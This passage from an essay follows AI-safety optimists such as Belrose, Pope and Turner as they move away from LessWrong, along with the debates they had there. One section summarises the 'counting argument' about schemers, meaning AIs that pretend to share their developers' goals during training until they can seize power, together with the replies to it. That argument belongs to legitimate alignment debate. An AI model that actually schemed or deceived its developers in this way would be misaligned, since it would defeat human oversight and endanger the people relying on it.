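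Someone else replied that this was "playing dumb", because the communities around LessWrong were clearly pessimistic and the optimists had branded themselves in reaction to them. Both had a point. Shah, Alexander and Wentworth were much more hopeful than Yudkowsky, but none of them was as confident as Belrose and Pope, and a 5% cutoff would exclude all three.

"The benefits and risks of optimism (about AI safety)", written by a novelist, objected to the word "optimism". Optimism had served the novelist well after publishers rejected three books, because another failure would have done little harm. But the novelist considered it a bad guide to eating unknown mushrooms or building a machine that could end humanity, and feared that politicians, who like good news, would pay attention to respected researchers with an organization called AI Optimism. Belrose answered that she meant a belief about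 the facts, not a cheerful temperament. She thought gloomy people were more likely to go into AI safety, and said later posts would explain why so many of them were too pessimistic.

### The essay on counting schemers

On 27 February 2024, Belrose and Pope posted one of the promised replies to the pessimists, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, on the site's blog and on LessWrong. It answered a report by Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, on whether training might produce a schemer, an AI that pretends to share its developers' goals until it can seize power. According to the counting argument, a schemer could have almost any final goal and still behave well in training, while an honest AI would need a fairly specific one. There would therefore be more possible schemers than honest AIs, so training would probably produce a schemer.

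Pope had first answered Carlsmith on Twitter, then copied the answer to LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. He imagined an image generator that draws a llama in its early layers, deletes it, and then draws what the user asked for. It could draw any of countless llamas, but it would need to use some of its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, to draw and delete them. In a network that skips the llama, those parameters can take almost any value, so many more settings produce a network that draws the requested image directly than one that draws a llama first. Pope thought a schemer's secret goal was an unnecessary extra step of the same kind.

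The essay applied the counting argument to a case where everyone knows the answer. Suppose a network is learning to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999 to the power of 100 million ways to assign a sum to every problem. In the experiment that Belrose and Pope cited, researchers trained a network on 992 problems. Nearly all the assignments that get those 992 right get almost every other problem wrong, so if training picked one of them at random, the network would fail on new problems, but real networks learn to add.

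Belrose and Pope cited work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues to show that networks are capable of the bad solutions. Goldstein's team deliberately trained networks to do almost perfectly on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones. These networks often had parameters close to those of good networks, yet ordinary training avoided them. Belrose and Pope concluded that you can't tell how likely an outcome is by counting the possible outcomes. Otherwise, anyone could give any event a 50% chance because it either happens or doesn't.

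This is a strong objection to the counting argument, but it doesn't show that schemers are rare. A network that has only memorized its examples fails on new ones, so researchers can see that training usually doesn't produce such networks. A schemer would pass the same tests on purpose. After reading a draft, Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he put more weight on a looser version of the argument, in which there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility should be taken seriously. They replied that many researchers had once felt the same way about memorization, and the evidence had proved them wrong.

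Belrose later worked on a way to measure what the two sides had been counting. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates how likely randomly chosen parameters are to produce a network that behaves like a given trained one. The method starts from the trained network and checks how far its parameters can move in various directions before its behaviour changes. Networks that had memorized their data occupied smaller regions of parameter space than networks that had learned the general pattern. This fits Pope's point about llamas, although the small regions could still far outnumber the large ones.

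### When Belrose and Pope stopped posting

Pope's author page on LessWrong, as of April 2025, shows when he began posting less often. The table leaves out his page for short notes.

| Period | Posts, including joint ones | Median karma |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2022 | 4 | 26 |
| July to December 2022 | 8 | 74 |
| January to June 2023 | 3 | 206 |
| July to December 2023 | 1 | 114 |
| January to June 2024 | 1 | 101 |
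| July 2024 to April 2025 | 0 | – |

Pope posted less even as his scores rose. His only post in the second half of 2023 was in July, four months before his website is known to have been open, so the site can't have caused the slowdown. The work of answering critics may have contributed. His eight posts from the second half of 2022 drew a total of 188 comments, while his two long essays from spring 2023 drew 298.

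The essay on counting arguments was the last post on Pope's LessWrong page. In it, he and Belrose promised another on the kinds of network that training tends to favour, but he hadn't posted one there by April 2025. sunwillrise remarked later that year that Pope spent all his time elsewhere. Pope therefore seems to have stopped posting on LessWrong in February 2024, though he may have gone on commenting for a while.

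Belrose's work was still reaching LessWrong in 2025, but after she had presented it elsewhere. A post there adapted her Twitter thread about her paper with Adam Scherlis.

### Turner's new home

Turner is a partial critic, but his farewell gives the clearest statement of why a dissenter left. In *Announcing turntrout.com, my new digital home* (2024), he wrote, "I don't want to be on LessWrong anymore." He said the site and parts of its community did not meet his standards for "discourse, truth-seeking, charity, and community health". He left most of the details for another time because he wanted the post to be happy. His complaints the year before about groupthink and arguments that changed nothing probably explain much of what he meant.

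He was also excited about the site he had built. He had spent months on it, made more than 2,220 recorded changes to its code and paid an artist $270.94 for an animated pond. He copied all 120 of his LessWrong posts to it. He planned to keep sharing new work on LessWrong but, with a few exceptions, not to read or answer the comments there. His own site would have no comments, but readers could email him.

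Several features of Turner's site address things he had complained about. He had criticized loose analogies in arguments about AI risk, so he offered $50 to anyone who found an analogy in his own posts since July 2022 with no account of why the two cases should work alike, or $10 if that account existed but he had left it out. He also started a page of his mistakes, added forecasts that show how his beliefs change, and gave readers a way to check when he had written something. If pessimists had kept records like these in 2019, the later argument about what they had expected would have been much shorter. But critics lost the chance to post objections directly under his essays, where other readers would see them.

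Turner did make an exception for the comments on *Announcing turntrout.com, my new digital home*, where much of the discussion was about fonts, colours and the site's distracting pond. He evidently had no objection to discussing subjects other than AI risk with LessWrong's users. The longest set of suggestions came from gwern, a pseudonymous essayist with an elaborate website, who gave Turner's four stars out of five. Four months later Turner had made about 1,300 more changes, some in response to this advice, and was still discussing the design.

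He also kept discussing AI risk in person. After reading a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay on counting arguments, he wrote a memo for a retreat, where he had dozens of conversations he found interesting. He thought the alignment field rested partly on confused ideas, and he was worried because campaigners in Washington were basing some of their proposals on them. Persuading a few more forum users may therefore have seemed less urgent to him than before.

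### Barnett's reply to the book

Barnett is a weaker example of an optimist who left. In November 2025, he and his colleagues published *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* on the Effective Altruism Forum in reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current training methods would produce AIs with alien preferences, and that these AIs, once powerful enough, would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Barnett and his colleagues complained that the book relied on extended metaphors, did not state its premises clearly and offered no theory that data could refute.

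Two years earlier, Barnett had asked LessWrong's pessimists why they hadn't written down their expectations about models like GPT-4. The reply to the book shows that he still thought this complaint worth arguing. Because the book was for the general public, he also had a good reason to answer it where people who don't read LessWrong would see it.

### Which reasons fit the dates

The best-supported reason for the AI Optimism site is that its founders wanted a wider audience. Less than three months after Byrnes's reply, Pope told Oregon State University that he thought it "morally important" to bring better-informed views of AI into the general conversation. He said that he and others who did not expect doom were trying to put together resources to do this. He didn't name the site, but the description fits it. By then he was appearing on podcasts and posting on Twitter, and he put the chance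 of "pure AI doom" below 1%.

When Pope finished his first degree in 2019, he feared that AI was on course to end badly. His worries eased while he was studying how small changes to a film review could reverse a language model's judgment of it. People who read Yudkowsky's *Time* article calling for a shutdown were unlikely to come across a 39-minute rebuttal on LessWrong, so a public campaign made sense even if the forum had treated Pope well.

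Belrose talked about shared values and an optimist community, which suggests that she also wanted to build a movement. That would have been hard on a site where most of the active writers disagreed with her. Another likely audience was machine learning researchers, many of whom have never liked LessWrong's way of discussing AI. Her paper with Scherlis was written for people like them. But this is a guess based on what she published, as neither she nor Pope gave it as a reason.

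Poor treatment on LessWrong doesn't explain very well why the site opened. Pope's most popular essay had appeared on LessWrong eight months earlier, and both the disagreement votes on Belrose's reply to Byrnes and the dismissive response from Soares came after the site opened. The votes and the response could still help explain why Pope and Belrose later drifted away. Pope was certainly losing patience when he answered Soares. He wrote that he was "more frustrated and annoyed" than unimpressed, and suspected Soares of skimming until he recognized something he had already rejected, then repeating his old reply. Pope called this a bad habit for anyone who wanted to be able to change their mind. Belrose's comments on LessWrong may also have been badly received before the site opened, since the user who described her "wall of downvotes" in April 2024 did not say when it had begun.

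Turner's reason for leaving is clearer than the other writers'. He cited the forum's standards, and a year earlier he had said that arguing there achieved little. New jobs could have taken up some of these writers' time, but Turner did not mention one in his farewell.

### Other writers who post less

Sunwillrise's mention of Pope and Turner was part of a thread about a longer list of writers who were absent or less active. Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander were down to about one comment every three months. Wei Dai, a respected writer on decision theory, hadn't written a post in over a year, and Richard Ngo had slowed down considerably. Roko, a pessimist, commented much less than he had a decade earlier. Hostility to optimists can't be why Yudkowsky and Roko wrote less.

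Gwern, also on the list, had left mainly because a personal site was more rewarding. Gwern had more ideas for essays than time to write them, got less out of arguing than before, and could add whatever features an essay needed to the site. Alexander also had a financial reason, since gwern estimated that each post on Alexander's own blog was worth thousands of dollars. Gwern would have been suspicious of anyone who wrote as much on LessWrong in 2025 as in 2015, but was more concerned that so few new writers had replaced the old ones.

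Some of this applies to Turner, who was proud of his site and had also grown tired of arguing. But unlike gwern, Turner had a complaint about how the forum treated people. The two kinds of reason can reinforce each other, because a writer who feels unwelcome has more to gain from building a site and, once the site is good, less reason to put up with unpleasant comment threads.

Another reason gwern gave was that LessWrong, once a more general technology forum, had narrowed as people came to expect powerful AI sooner. In October 2020 gwern had started a Reddit forum for technical news about ever-larger AI models, to provide "more centrist" coverage and avoid flooding LessWrong with it. Ruby denied that the LessWrong team had narrowed the site, saying the team had worked to keep other subjects alive but many people now came for AI. Gwern's decision suggests that someone could think LessWrong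 was the wrong place for ordinary AI research without having been badly received there.

Another participant, Ben Pace, thought any explanation should start from the fact that most people don't keep blogging for ten years, because their lives change and writing stops being one of their main hobbies. That is a sensible baseline for people who had been on the forum since its early days, but it explains less about Pope, who stopped posting within a year of his greatest success. To separate the forum's effect from ordinary turnover, someone would have to compare the shares of optimists and pessimists active in 2023 who were still writing there two years later.

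### What the moves cost

LessWrong lost authors who would defend their work. Readers still saw some of Turner's essays after November 2024, but could no longer expect him to answer their objections. Sam Marks had asked Belrose and Pope to defend their idea of using each generation of AI to control the next, but their essay on counting arguments was about scheming instead. Byrnes published his most thorough criticism of Pope in January 2025, eleven months after Pope's last post on the site. As the optimists stayed away, LessWrong's newer readers would increasingly learn their arguments from opponents.

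The optimists lost some good critics by moving, and their new venues have other faults. Gwern complained that people on Discord write short comments that everyone forgets once they scroll off the screen, and that nothing there leads writers to longer work. Another user found Discord's search good enough to recover old posts, but gwern had often failed to find conversations without remembering an exact phrase. Someone else in the thread said Twitter's search had also been broken for some time. An optimist who makes a good argument in either place may reach more people that day, but a sceptical reader will have trouble finding it a year later. Pope partly avoided this problem by copying his tweets about llamas to the forums.

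Turner also wrote that he missed being part of a community and sharing his work with it, and that his life had lost "a certain touch of magic" over the past few years. He hoped letters from readers would bring some of it back, though he doubted that his site would ever become a community.
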